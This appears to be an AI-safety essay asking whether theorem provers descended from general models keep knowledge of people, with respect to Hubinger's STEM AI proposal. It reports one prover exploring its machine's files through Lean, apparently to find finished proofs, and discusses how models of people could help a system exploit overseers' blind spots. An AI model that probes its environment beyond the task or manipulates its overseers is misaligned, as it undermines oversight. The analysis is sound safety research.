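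The 7B line of DeepSeek provers falls between these two. Its ancestors were trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in their general, coding and mathematics stages, or roughly 640 per weight, and nobody has shown how much of their capacity this used. Marek and colleagues measured how well their models still predicted the old text but did not try to recover what was missing, so some of it may have been dormant. But a model with no spare capacity can't store something new without losing something else. The slow damage that Palit and colleagues found is a further worry for any prover with a long training run.

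An ability as widely useful as tracking people's beliefs, which a base model learns from a great many stories, seems more likely to be dormant than erased. Dormancy is more likely in the large provers than in the 7B ones, and for general social skills than for rarely mentioned facts.

### A retraining test for a prover

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether the lost abilities are erased or only dormant. It needs the prover, its base model and a control with the same design and mathematical training as the prover, but no text about people or AI systems in its pretraining.

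Researchers could do part of this work without retraining. They could subtract the base model's weights from the prover's and remove the strongest direction from each matrix of differences, as Palit and colleagues did. If the prover then answers the passport question and others like it, the knowledge must have been in its weights already. The control's weights would not help in this calculation, because separately trained networks can store the same knowledge in different places.

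Researchers could also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell whether Anna believes the passport is in the drawer or the suitcase. The stories should be written so that the order of the places doesn't give the answer away, and the probe should do better on the prover than on the control. Even that result wouldn't settle the matter, because the probe may learn to solve the puzzle from traces of the story's wording, and if the network does represent Anna's belief, that representation may not affect what the network writes. Failure would also be inconclusive, since a probe reads only what is active on a given prompt. Deeb and Roger point out that probes failed on models treated with one unlearning method, although hand-crafted prompts could still extract the knowledge.

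The researchers would retrain all three models with the same short course of ordinary conversation and social questions on a few topics, such as surprise parties. They would then count the training steps each model needed to reach, say, 70% on topics outside the course, such as secrets at work. Self-knowledge needs more care, because a model would learn the answer directly from an example that names its maker. The researchers might train the models on questions about whether they have bodies, then test whether they can tell how they came to write proofs. The base model has to take the same course, since a base model without chat training may have had little self-knowledge to lose.

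Psychologists call the effort saved by having learned something before "savings", and the same idea works here. If N is the number of steps a model needs, then

savings = (N of control − N of prover) / (N of control − N of base)

These results are invented:

| Model | Steps to reach 70% | Savings | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 100% | Knowledge present and easy to reach |
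| Prover, fast recovery | 60 | 99% | Dormant |
| Prover, middling recovery | 2,000 | 50% | Partly erased |
| Prover, slow recovery | 3,800 | 5% | Mostly erased |
| Control | 4,000 | 0% | Never present |

If the result is intermediate, the researchers would need to break it down by topic, because some topics may have come back within 50 steps and others hardly at all. Slow recovery could also mean that the mathematical training had made the prover slow to learn anything. To check, the researchers could measure how quickly all three models learn something new to each, such as the rules of an invented card game.

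The method works only if the control learns slowly. If it also reached 70% in 60 steps, the course would be teaching the skill, and the prover's quick recovery would not show that its ability had been dormant. Real models can be slow enough. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models whose developers had filtered dangerous topics out of their pretraining data resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on those topics. Training a control the size of Goedel-Prover-V2 32B would be very expensive, but it would be cheaper to start with a small base model, prover and control, on the scale of the story models in Jain and colleagues' study.

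## AlphaProof: a narrow prover with Gemini around it

Every prover discussed so far is either a general language model or a descendant of one. AlphaProof, a Lean prover built by Google DeepMind, is neither, although people often describe it as a version of Gemini, Google's family of general models.

The mistaken belief that AlphaProof was built on Gemini probably goes back to the system's first announcement. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) described AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model coupled with AlphaZero, the company's method for learning chess and Go by self-play. It did not name the language model, but it did say that Gemini translated problems into Lean and was the basis of two other systems described on the same page. The technical account, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement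 learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), came more than a year later. It describes a separate network with 3 billion weights, pretrained on code and mathematics, with Gemini used only for supporting work.

### A proof state in, a tactic out

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. A tactic is a short Lean command that changes what remains to be proved. Before each one, Lean prints the proof state, which lists the available facts and the goal. For the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p", the state is

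```lean
p q : Prop
h : p ∧ q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

The last line is the goal. The network reads this text and outputs a few tactics worth trying, along with an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need.

The estimate follows from the reward. Each tactic costs one point, and when a goal splits into parts, only the longest branch counts. The tactic "constructor" splits the goal above into q and p, and each part then takes one more tactic, so the total is

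−1 + min(−1, −1) = −2

Proving the theorem in a single tactic would score −1, which is better.

A search program runs the suggested tactics in Lean and passes the resulting states back to the network. A tactic that seems to leave the proof d steps long gets a basic score of 0.99^(d−1), using the setting in Hubert and colleagues' supplement. A two-step route scores 0.99 and a fifty-step route about 0.61. The search also adds a bonus for tactics it has seldom tried, so that one poor estimate doesn't keep it from trying a good one. When a goal splits into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any part does.

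### What the network learned from

Hubert and colleagues pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, making roughly 50 passes over it. The network learned to predict the next token and to fill in missing text. They left out all Lean code so that the network could not memorise formal proofs of the test problems.

They then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 pairs from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Each pair consisted of a proof state and the tactic a person had used there. The tactics totaled only 5 million tokens, or about 17 each. This stage took around 10 TPU days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), compared with 80,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

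The team had about 80 million formal problems for reinforcement learning. A program picked a problem and decided at random whether the network should try to prove or disprove it. The network learned only from attempts that Lean confirmed, except that a tenth of its training examples still came from Mathlib.

The resulting proofs don't read like human writing. In the samples that Hubert and colleagues publish, the network often uses the word "and" as a variable name. One proof, about an integral, includes the case in which there are no real numbers. Lean accepts this, but a mathematician would hardly show it to a reader. The samples look very different from DeepSeek-Prover-V2's pages of "But we can do better". AlphaProof's network may still know something about readers, since the samples would look the same if training had never rewarded it for using that knowledge.

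AlphaProof became a strong prover despite its narrow pretraining. With two minutes on one TPU per problem, it solved 27.9% of a held-out set of Putnam problems. The best published results of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover on the same problems were 5.3% and 1.6%. AlphaProof also had a search program and an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that narrow text works better than general text.

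### Gemini's three jobs

Gemini's largest role was translating problems into Lean. Like the Goedel-Prover team, Hubert and colleagues had too few Lean problems, so they fine-tuned a general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to translate more. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand as a starting set. Gemini then translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and AlphaProof checked each translation by trying to prove it equivalent to that version. Adding the successful translations brought the training set to about 70,000 examples.

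The finished translator turned roughly 1 million problems into the 80 million formal ones by writing many versions of each. On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly on the first try. Its mistakes did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can prove or disprove. Translation used about 100,000 TPU days, more than the reinforcement learning.

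Gemini's second role was to propose answers. Many olympiad problems ask the contestant to find an answer and then prove it, but AlphaProof needs a definite statement to prove. At the 2024 olympiad, the public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python for calculations, suggested the candidates.

Gemini also wrote variants of problems that were too hard for AlphaProof to solve directly. Given examples from a collection of 791 problem-variant pairs, it produced simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Ordinary programs added more by altering a problem's assumptions or goal. Together they produced hundreds of thousands of variants for each hard problem, and a copy of AlphaProof's network trained on them until it could solve the original.

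The network gets Gemini's writing as problems to solve rather than answers to imitate. It learns to predict tactics from Mathlib and from its own successful searches. Subliminal learning also seems unlikely, because the network and Gemini didn't start from the same weights.

### One problem from the 2024 olympiad

Problem 1 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

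⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. (The brackets mean rounding down.) The answer is the even integers. For α = 2, for example, the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n.

Experts translated the problem into Lean by hand and left a gap for the answer. The judges had said they mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal problem. In a side experiment, the Gemini translator also translated this problem correctly.

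The gap is where an understanding of people matters most. The Lean theorem has the form S = A, where S is the set of numbers that satisfy the condition and A is the answer. Someone could write S again in place of A. The theorem would then be true and trivial to prove, but no examiner would give it marks. Lean has no rule against this, because what counts as an answer depends on what the people who set the problem want to know.

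Gemini proposed 500 answers. If one was "all integers", AlphaProof could refute it by taking α = 1 and n = 2, since 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2. That proof needs no information about who proposed the answer. AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong answers to this problem, with a limit of ten minutes on each, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, the hardest of the contest.

Gemini then wrote variants of the problem, and AlphaProof trained on them for two to three days before it found a proof. Lean checked the proof, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave it full marks.

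| Stage | Who or what does it | Is a model of people present? | Is one needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the problem | Experts at the contest, Gemini for the training problems | Yes | Yes, to judge what the setter meant |
| Proposing answers | Gemini | Yes | Somewhat, to know what counts as an answer |
| Refuting wrong answers | AlphaProof | Untested | No |
| Writing variants | Gemini and ordinary programs | Yes, in Gemini | No, though human examples help |
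| Finding the proof | AlphaProof | Untested | No |
| Checking the proof | Lean | No | No |

The whole system therefore includes all of Gemini 1.5 Pro's knowledge of people. Anyone comparing AlphaProof with STEM AI has to say whether they mean the whole system or only the proof network.

### The network and the four conditions

The proof network has much narrower training data than the provers built on a general base model, though it is unclear how narrow. Hubert and colleagues describe the pretraining text as code and mathematics, but when they explain how they kept test problems out of it, they write that pretraining used "a broad web corpus". Both descriptions could be true if they selected the mathematical text from a large collection of web pages, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath. If the phrase means general web text, the network was trained on much more text about people than the main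 description suggests.

Even pure code and mathematics contain some information about their writers and readers. A programmer may comment that nobody should change a function because the accounts team relies on it, and a manual writer may warn beginners about a mistake. The network passed over the text 50 times, so it had many chances to learn from even rare remarks like these.

Still, such passages contain less about people than novels and family quarrels do. Few of them would require the network to track a false belief like Anna's about her passport, and even fewer involve one person deceiving another. If the network formed a model of people, it is probably a weak one. The later training did not reward using that model, although the experiments on forgetting suggest that some of it could remain in the network unused.

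Nobody can find out by asking the network, because it normally receives a Lean proof state and returns a tactic, which the team limited to 64 tokens in the Mathlib stage. A researcher could rewrite the passport question as a Lean theorem, but she would have to spell out who saw what and how beliefs follow from it. She would then have done the social reasoning herself and left the network only the logic. Testing the network's own social reasoning would require retraining it or using a probe.

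The case that the network lacks a self-model is stronger, because it had no chat training to give it a name or a role. The nearest thing it has is its estimate of the remaining steps, which partly reflects its own skill because it learned from the lengths of proofs its own searches found. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* would count this as self-awareness, but only because its standard is very loose.

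AlphaProof also has little reason to think about anything but the theorem while it works. This is harder to check than in a prover like DeepSeek-Prover-V2, because AlphaProof doesn't write a chain of thought, one of the few places where unrelated thoughts might show.

Hubert and colleagues report only mathematical tests, and there seems to be no published test of what AlphaProof knows about people or about itself. The argument that it knows little about either is based on its training data and what its training rewarded.

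### In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini does the proving

AlphaProof Nexus, DeepMind's 2026 successor to AlphaProof, reverses the roles of Gemini and AlphaProof. Gemini 3.1 Pro now writes the proofs, and AlphaProof is an optional tool it can call to fill gaps (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026). Gemini reasons in ordinary language, edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again. AlphaProof appears to be much the same network as before, since *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which compares it with Nexus, lists it as a slightly updated version with 3 billion weights.

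Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the two models working on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. Gemini guessed that they do not and sketched a proof with four gaps. AlphaProof filled three. Gemini called the fourth "too monolithic" and broke it into three smaller statements, all of which AlphaProof proved. Adjusting its work to AlphaProof's abilities required Gemini to have a simple model of AlphaProof, though not of a person.

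The full version of Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The researchers then tried other versions on those nine:

| System | Problems solved, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean, without AlphaProof | 9 |
| AlphaProof alone | 0 |
| A smaller Gemini model (3.0 Flash) with Lean | 0 |
| The same smaller model with AlphaProof as a tool | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had 100 attempts at each problem. AlphaProof ran without the days of training on variants that it had at the olympiad, so the comparison doesn't show its full ability. The full version had already solved all nine problems, and the other versions might have done better or worse on different ones. But a strong general model was enough on these problems, and AlphaProof could not make up for a weaker one. On two of the harder problems, though, the full version cost between a fifth and a half as much as Gemini working without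 AlphaProof or shared attempts.

The prompts show how much has changed since the original AlphaProof. One describes Gemini as a world-class mathematician, then cites George Dantzig, who solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework, and adds, "Believe in your ability to find creative solutions where others might not." It is unclear whether this helps, but the prompt is written for a model that can use encouragement and a story about another person. The original AlphaProof worked from Lean proof states, which contain neither.

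The full version also brings back judgments of how good a proof looks, which Lean's pass-or-fail check had removed. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks unfinished proofs by how plausible, clear and original they seem, and the system works more often on those with high ranks. Lean still decides whether a finished proof counts, but until then a proof that merely looks convincing can get more work. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined highly ranked attempts at problems the system had failed to solve, they found several that depended on supposedly well-known results that Gemini had made up.

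Other groups now build provers in a similar way. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses a simpler agent, in which a language model works with Lean and ordinary mathematical software. Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus researchers works, says the strongest current systems are typically built on general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro.

*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (October 2026) gives an example of what a more general prover may do with its freedom. The researchers compared their own prover with Nexus on six of the Erdős problems, using a computer without internet access or existing solutions. They noticed the model using Lean to explore the computer's files, and it may have been looking for library theorems or finished proofs. To discourage this, they told the model that it was isolated, a fact about its own situation that AlphaProof's proof network never needed.

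## What a prover loses when general text is left out

AlphaProof became a strong prover after pretraining on data described as code and mathematics, although it relied on Gemini to translate most of its problems. Most developers instead start from a model trained on a large part of the web.

### Reasons to start from a general model

A general model can sketch a proof in words before anyone writes Lean, as DeepSeek-V3 did for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It can also read problems written in ordinary language. A prover that knows only a formal language needs a person or another model to translate them first.

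Formal proofs are also scarce. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, note that one of the largest collections, drawn from five proof systems, came to about 500 megabytes, while GitHub holds terabytes of Python code. A network that starts with random weights has to learn from such a collection how brackets match and what an assumption is for, most of which a general model has already learned from other text.

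The last reason is cost. Fine-tuning the first Goedel-Prover was quick because DeepSeek had already done the expensive pretraining. A team that left out general text would have to do its own pretraining from scratch.

### The pretraining comparison in GPT-f

An early experiment at OpenAI measured how much general text helps. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes GPT-f, a prover for Metamath, a formal language in which every step substitutes terms into an earlier theorem. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, one can use the rule that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. The prover must supply the third thing, and the proof in Metamath's library uses 4 + 1. This leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5. The term 4 + 1 does not appear in the original goal, which is why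 Polu and Sutskever hoped a language model could help.

They trained networks of two sizes on about 3 million proof steps from the library, after different kinds of pretraining, and tested them on about 1,000 theorems that they had held back:

| Pretraining | Theorems proved, 160 million weights | Theorems proved, 700 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| General web text | 32.34% | 39.61% |
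| General web text, then code | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| General web text, then a mathematical mix | 34.79% | 42.56% |

The mathematical mix was one third code, one third research papers and one third questions and answers from a mathematics website.

General text raised the larger network's score by 8 points, and the mathematical mix raised it by another 3. Training used 260 billion tokens of general text and only 16 billion of the mix, so the mix helped more per token. General text raised the smaller network's score by only 3.4 points. If larger networks benefit more, leaving out general text could lower a modern prover's score more than it lowered GPT-f's, though modern provers also have far more formal problems to train on.

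Polu and Sutskever did not pretrain any network on mathematical text alone, the run that would matter most for STEM AI, so we can't tell whether the web text taught anything that enough mathematics would not have. They suspected that pretraining gave the network features useful for formal reasoning, but conceded that most of these might be shallow and concern syntax. They took the mix's advantage over plain code, about ten theorems in the larger network, as a sign that some features were deeper.

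GPT-f was a weak prover by today's standards. *MiniF2F* (2021), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that a version with 700 million weights solved 1.3% of the test problems on the first attempt. The low score was partly due to the length of Metamath proofs, which are very long.

### Geometry from random diagrams

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, was trained without any human prose. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes both that system and its successor. Each combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules about angles, lengths and ratios until it can derive nothing new.

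The engine gets stuck when a proof needs a point that isn't in the problem. Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A standard trick is to add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal. The language model suggests points like D.

To make training examples without human-written problems or solutions, a program draws random diagrams, and the engine deduces every fact it can. If a diagram contains the four points above, the engine will find the equal angles. The program then works backwards to find what the proof needed. Since D appears in the proof but not in the statement, the example teaches the network to suggest D.

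The first AlphaGeometry trained from scratch on 100 million such examples. On a set of 30 olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14 and the full system solved 25. On a larger set of 50, covering all the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, the full system solved 27. AlphaGeometry 2 trained on about 300 million theorems and solved 42 of those 50, slightly more than an average gold medallist would.

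Much of AlphaGeometry 2 takes only its network design and training software from Gemini. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of its networks from scratch and made others by retraining Gemini models that had already specialised in mathematics. They compared the two approaches using networks with about 3 billion weights. The pretrained network was better at first, but after 200 billion tokens of geometry the other had caught up, and they did equally well on the 50 problems. The two networks tended to suggest slightly different points, so running them together gave better results.

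This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of general text, because the pretrained network was already specialized for mathematics. Still, its early advantage disappeared, whereas the benefit of pretraining remained in GPT-f. The supply of examples probably explains the difference. GPT-f without pretraining trained on the same billion or so tokens about 18 times, while the geometry program could keep generating new diagrams.

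Other branches of mathematics lack such a supply. AlphaGeometry's formal language had only nine kinds of statement, such as "these four points lie on a circle", and could express 66% of the olympiad problems. The successor's language covers 88%, but it can't express inequalities, solid geometry or problems about an arbitrary number of points. In a language this small, an engine can work out everything its rules imply about a diagram. No comparable program can list what follows from the axioms of arithmetic, where a proof may need a new function or a lemma harder than the theorem.

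Even in geometry, the system still needed problems translated from ordinary language into its formal language. Gemini translated 33 of the 44 problems that the formal language could express, using a few dozen examples that people had translated by hand.

Language models have since caught up with the specialised systems. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent built on a language model with 32 billion weights. After training on 13,000 examples, it solved 44 of the 50 problems, with 256 attempts at each. That is only two more than AlphaGeometry 2 solved, which is too small a difference to mean much. But the agent used less than a ten-thousandth as many geometry examples, not counting anything its base model was trained on beforehand.

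### Mathematics from axioms alone

Minimo, built by Poesia and colleagues, starts with even less, only random weights and the axioms of one field. In their experiments, the field was propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. Minimo makes up statements, tries to prove them and trains on the results. As it improves, it aims for statements that are difficult but that it can still prove.

A network with random weights would normally produce gibberish, so a program allows only symbols that keep the statement well formed. At first, Minimo can prove only 10–20% of the statements it makes up, but it can also learn from failed searches. While trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it may come across a proof that 2 + 1 = 3, and it then trains on that proof as if it had been the goal. Without this extra training, Minimo ended up proposing only easy statements.

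After five rounds with 200 new statements in each, the researchers tested Minimo on theorems that people had chosen: 35 results from a classic logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Minimo got steadily better at both, learning to prove results that are early exercises for a student. It needed all five rounds to prove that if "A and B" implies C, then A implies that B implies C. In arithmetic, it learned to prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

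Its own statements became longer without becoming more interesting. In group theory, where e is the element that changes nothing, the one with the longest proof was

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

One of Minimo's theorems takes nine steps to prove, but no mathematician would want to know it. This is partly because Minimo can't reuse theorems it has proved, so it has to start every proof from the axioms. Poesia and colleagues also stress that the rules of mathematics don't determine which statements are worth proving. A prover that reads mathematicians' papers may pick up some of their taste, and a sense of what interests mathematicians is already a limited model of people.

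Minimo attempted about a thousand of its own statements in each field, while AlphaProof had 80 million problems to practise on. Minimo's modest results therefore don't show how far a much larger system could get from axioms alone.

### Cutting a subject out of general text

A developer who wants the benefits of general text might keep most of it and remove only the unwanted subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers removed biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the total. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

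The filtered models withstood retraining on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could. They could still use the dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

Removing whole documents is imprecise, because a model can still learn from fragments in the documents that remain. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026) mention this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and filter individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In the strictest version, they replaced each marked token with a placeholder, and the model never learned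 to predict the original.

On medical text, Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly below unfiltered models in biology, and about the same as them in other subjects. The largest needed roughly 13 times as much retraining to recover its medical ability as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

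These studies did not try to remove knowledge of people, so they don't test the argument that it would be harder to remove. Medicine and virology have their own vocabularies, but the sentence "Anna looked in the drawer because she hadn't seen Tom move the passport" teaches a model something about false beliefs without using any specialist words. To remove such text, a classifier would have to mark names, pronouns, verbs of seeing and wanting, and most explanations of why people act. These also appear in recipes, product reviews and answers on a mathematics forum.

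The filter's mistakes would also matter more. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some tokens and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 500 billion tokens and a filter misses 1% of what it should remove. If medicine makes up 5% of the corpus, 250 million medical tokens get through, compared with 2.5 billion tokens that reveal something about how people think if such text makes up half the corpus.

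Filtering can also damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Biology suffered slightly because it overlaps with medicine, but knowledge of people overlaps with nearly everything people write, including their explanations of proofs. A filter strict enough to remove it might leave little more than formulas, tables and uncommented code. It would then be simpler to choose what to keep than what to remove, and the developer would be back to a narrow corpus without most of the benefits of general text.

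Filtering looks more promising for removing self-knowledge. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI by discarding about the same share of their documents as *Deep Ignorance* did. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about how developers test and monitor AI systems, and they expect their results to carry over. A prover built this way would still understand people in general, but it would know less about its own situation and the particular people who check it.

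### Whether narrow training can compete

The first of Hubinger's two questions about competitiveness is whether a leading team could do the training without losing its lead. For STEM AI, he thought this would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with domains such as language. That comparison is now harder to make, because most of the leading provers are language models, and improvements in general models carry over to proofs.

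How much a prover loses from narrow training seems to depend mainly on how many good problems its developer can obtain without general text. In olympiad geometry there was no clear loss. GPT-f had a limited supply of proofs, and its larger network without pretraining proved about a quarter fewer theorems than its best pretrained one. AlphaProof had plenty of problems, but only because a general model had translated them.

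In 2026 the best results come from general models like those in AlphaProof Nexus and EasyProver. These results don't show how much of the advantage comes from general text, since the general models are very probably much larger than AlphaProof's network. A fair test would train two networks of the same size with the same amount of computation, one on general text and the other on mathematics and code, and then give both the same practice in Lean. The network trained on mathematics and code might run short of training text, since AlphaProof's team already reused its corpus many times.

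The second part of Hubinger's question is whether the finished system would be useful enough. He called this perhaps one of the biggest sticking points for STEM AI, since a system confined to technical problems can't do most of what people want from advanced AI. But he thought that AI for technical problems such as protein folding might bring larger economic gains than any other kind of advanced AI.

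He saw one important job that a STEM AI could not do: helping to make later AI systems safe. That work involves thinking about people and what they want, and the proposal's safety depends on the system never thinking about people. A successful STEM AI could therefore make it much easier to build other advanced AI systems without making those systems any more likely to be safe.

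## Whether the inherited knowledge defeats the purpose of STEM AI

A prover that descends from a general model probably keeps much of what that model knew about people, even if the knowledge no longer shows. How much this matters depends on why anyone wanted a system without it. Hubinger gives his own reason briefly and refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant, whose 2019 essay sets out four:

| Reason to avoid human models | Premise | Conclusion |
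|---|---|---|
| Less independent audits | A system that models people can aim at what looks good to them instead of what is good | People's approval of its output is weaker evidence that the output is good |
| Risk from bugs | A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge | The worst outcomes are worse if that knowledge covers people's values and mistakes |
| Mind crime | A model of a person may share whatever makes people matter morally | Running the system may mistreat someone |
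| Unexpected agents | Predicting people with goals may require a search that produces processes with goals | Parts of the system may work against its purpose |

Kumar and Garrabrant did not intend these arguments to be decisive, and they thought the last one added only a small risk. They wrote that developers should do human modelling very well if it is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. A retrained prover falls between the two, because it keeps knowledge of people from earlier training that nobody improved or removed.

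### The four reasons applied to a prover

The example for audits is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its developers try it on invented city data and like the results. Suppose half of its designs are good, and the developers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then the share of approved designs that are good is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

If the system knows what the developers like, it may be able to make a bad design look good. If they now approve 60% of the bad ones, the share falls to

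0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

Almost no bad Lean proofs should pass, however much the prover knows about people, because flattery and a confident tone have no effect on the kernel that checks them. The audit argument therefore hardly applies to the proof itself. It still applies wherever a person makes the judgement, for example about whether the formal statement captures the intended theorem.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe how a bug could turn knowledge of people into harm. A developer might get the sign of the objective wrong, so that the system pursues the opposite of what people want. They note that this would be less dangerous if the objective were abstract, such as solving puzzles. A prover with a reversed reward would learn to write proofs that fail, which would waste money but do little other harm. They also describe how an outsider might threaten things people value to extort an AI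 that cares about them. A prover may know what people value, but its mathematical training gives it no reason to protect those things.

The third way is manipulation, where the inherited knowledge matters more. A good model of human psychology would help a system predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss, whether the system learned that model from novels before its mathematical training or from conversations afterwards.

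The argument about mind crime concerns models that are running, so knowledge that goes unused while a prover works on a lemma gives little cause for concern. The argument about unexpected agents is harder to dismiss. The base model was trained to predict what people write, so if that kind of training produces processes with goals, the prover may have inherited them, and Lean's proof check can't show whether it did.

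### Garrabrant's case for distance

Garrabrant later thought that the essay had left out the best reason. In February 2021, he explained to Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, what he meant by calling human modelling "close" to manipulation. He was more concerned that overseers could not tell which of the two a system was doing than that the system would slip from one into the other.

If a tool could reveal when a network is representing someone's beliefs, overseers of a network built for physics could treat any such representation as a warning sign. A network that gives advice has to represent beliefs constantly, so its overseers would have to work out whether it is using them to help the person or to mislead her. Garrabrant thought that twenty years of serious work might produce tools that could separate thoughts about physics from thoughts about people in a superintelligent system, but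 he had no hope of tools that could separate manipulation from legitimate thoughts about people. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight but agreed that it becomes harder when a system's proper work is close to manipulation.

This argument concerns what a system thinks about while it works, so unused knowledge doesn't defeat it. But thoughts about people are a useful alarm only if they rarely occur during normal work. A prover that reasons like a student may guess that the problem-setter expects induction, or picture a reader who needs a simpler explanation. Its developers could ignore such alarms, but then they would have to decide which thoughts about people are harmless, and keeping the subject out was meant to avoid that decision. A network like AlphaProof's should cause fewer false alarms, though nobody has tested this.

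Garrabrant acknowledged that avoiding human models also carries a risk, because a system that works out how to reason without human examples may reason in an alien way that its developers can't follow. Starting from a general language model probably reduces this risk, since the prover at least writes in a form that people can read. Garrabrant regarded this risk as different in kind from the risk of human models and wanted researchers to investigate both. He thought it moderately likely that systems without human models are significantly easier to make safe, and saw a small chance that such systems could be enough to save the world.

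### Shah's replies

Shah's main objection, in a reply to the 2019 essay, is that a system needs information about people to be useful. He starts with all the ways an AI system could behave. Each bit of information about what people want halves that set, so 20 bits leave about one possibility in a million. A preference for actions with small side effects supplies relatively few bits. Doing what people want in a complicated situation takes many more, and a system that has them understands people well. If developers withhold those bits to keep the system from modelling people, they limit how well it can perform.

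This objection applies only partly to theorem proving because the bits can come from outside the prover. A mathematician chooses the theorem, someone writes it in Lean, and the prover doesn't need information about why anyone cares about it. Shah allowed that tools with formal specifications might be an exception, though he expected their usefulness to be limited. AlphaProof is consistent with both points, since its network could work from formal statements alone, but people or Gemini had to supply them.

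Shah's other reply concerns oversight. Developers can reward a system for its results alone, or they can also have people judge the steps it took. Garrabrant persuaded him that judgements about the steps carry more information about the judges than rewards for results do, so a system trained on them would learn about people. Shah guessed, using a number he admitted was made up, that such feedback might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system but add perhaps 1% in a sales system. He still saw this as a reason to accept human models, because overseeing a system's reasoning could make it considerably safer.

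Reinforcement learning rewards most provers for results, because Lean checks the proof and not how the prover found it. This training should therefore teach them little new about people, but it also lacks the human oversight that Shah valued. A developer who starts from a general model and then rewards only accepted proofs gets a prover with the general model's knowledge of people but without human oversight to compensate, at least during the mathematical stage.

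Shah also thought the balance changes as systems become more capable. He mostly accepted that a STEM system somewhat smarter than people would be less risky, because it would need to understand people to turn on them successfully. A vastly more intelligent one with goals might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people quickly. He feared such a system more than one that its developers had tried to train to be helpful.

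### The case that the purpose is defeated

Hubinger argues that a STEM AI would be much less able to trick us because it lacks complex models of humans. This argument doesn't apply to a prover that has inherited such models. A developer can still argue that the prover is safe, but only based on how it uses its knowledge or what it is able to output, and both can change after training.

Retraining a prover for a new use may restore its knowledge of people, even if no one intends this. Suppose a company turns a prover into a mathematics tutor by retraining it on a few hundred conversations in which a teacher finds out what a student has misunderstood. Teaching this way requires tracking another person's beliefs, which the base model learned to do from stories. The ability may come back quickly, as tool use did in Goedel-Prover-V2 after a hundred examples. If the weights are public, anyone can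 retrain the prover, including people who want to misuse it. Even without retraining, a prompt may be enough to bring back some of the knowledge.

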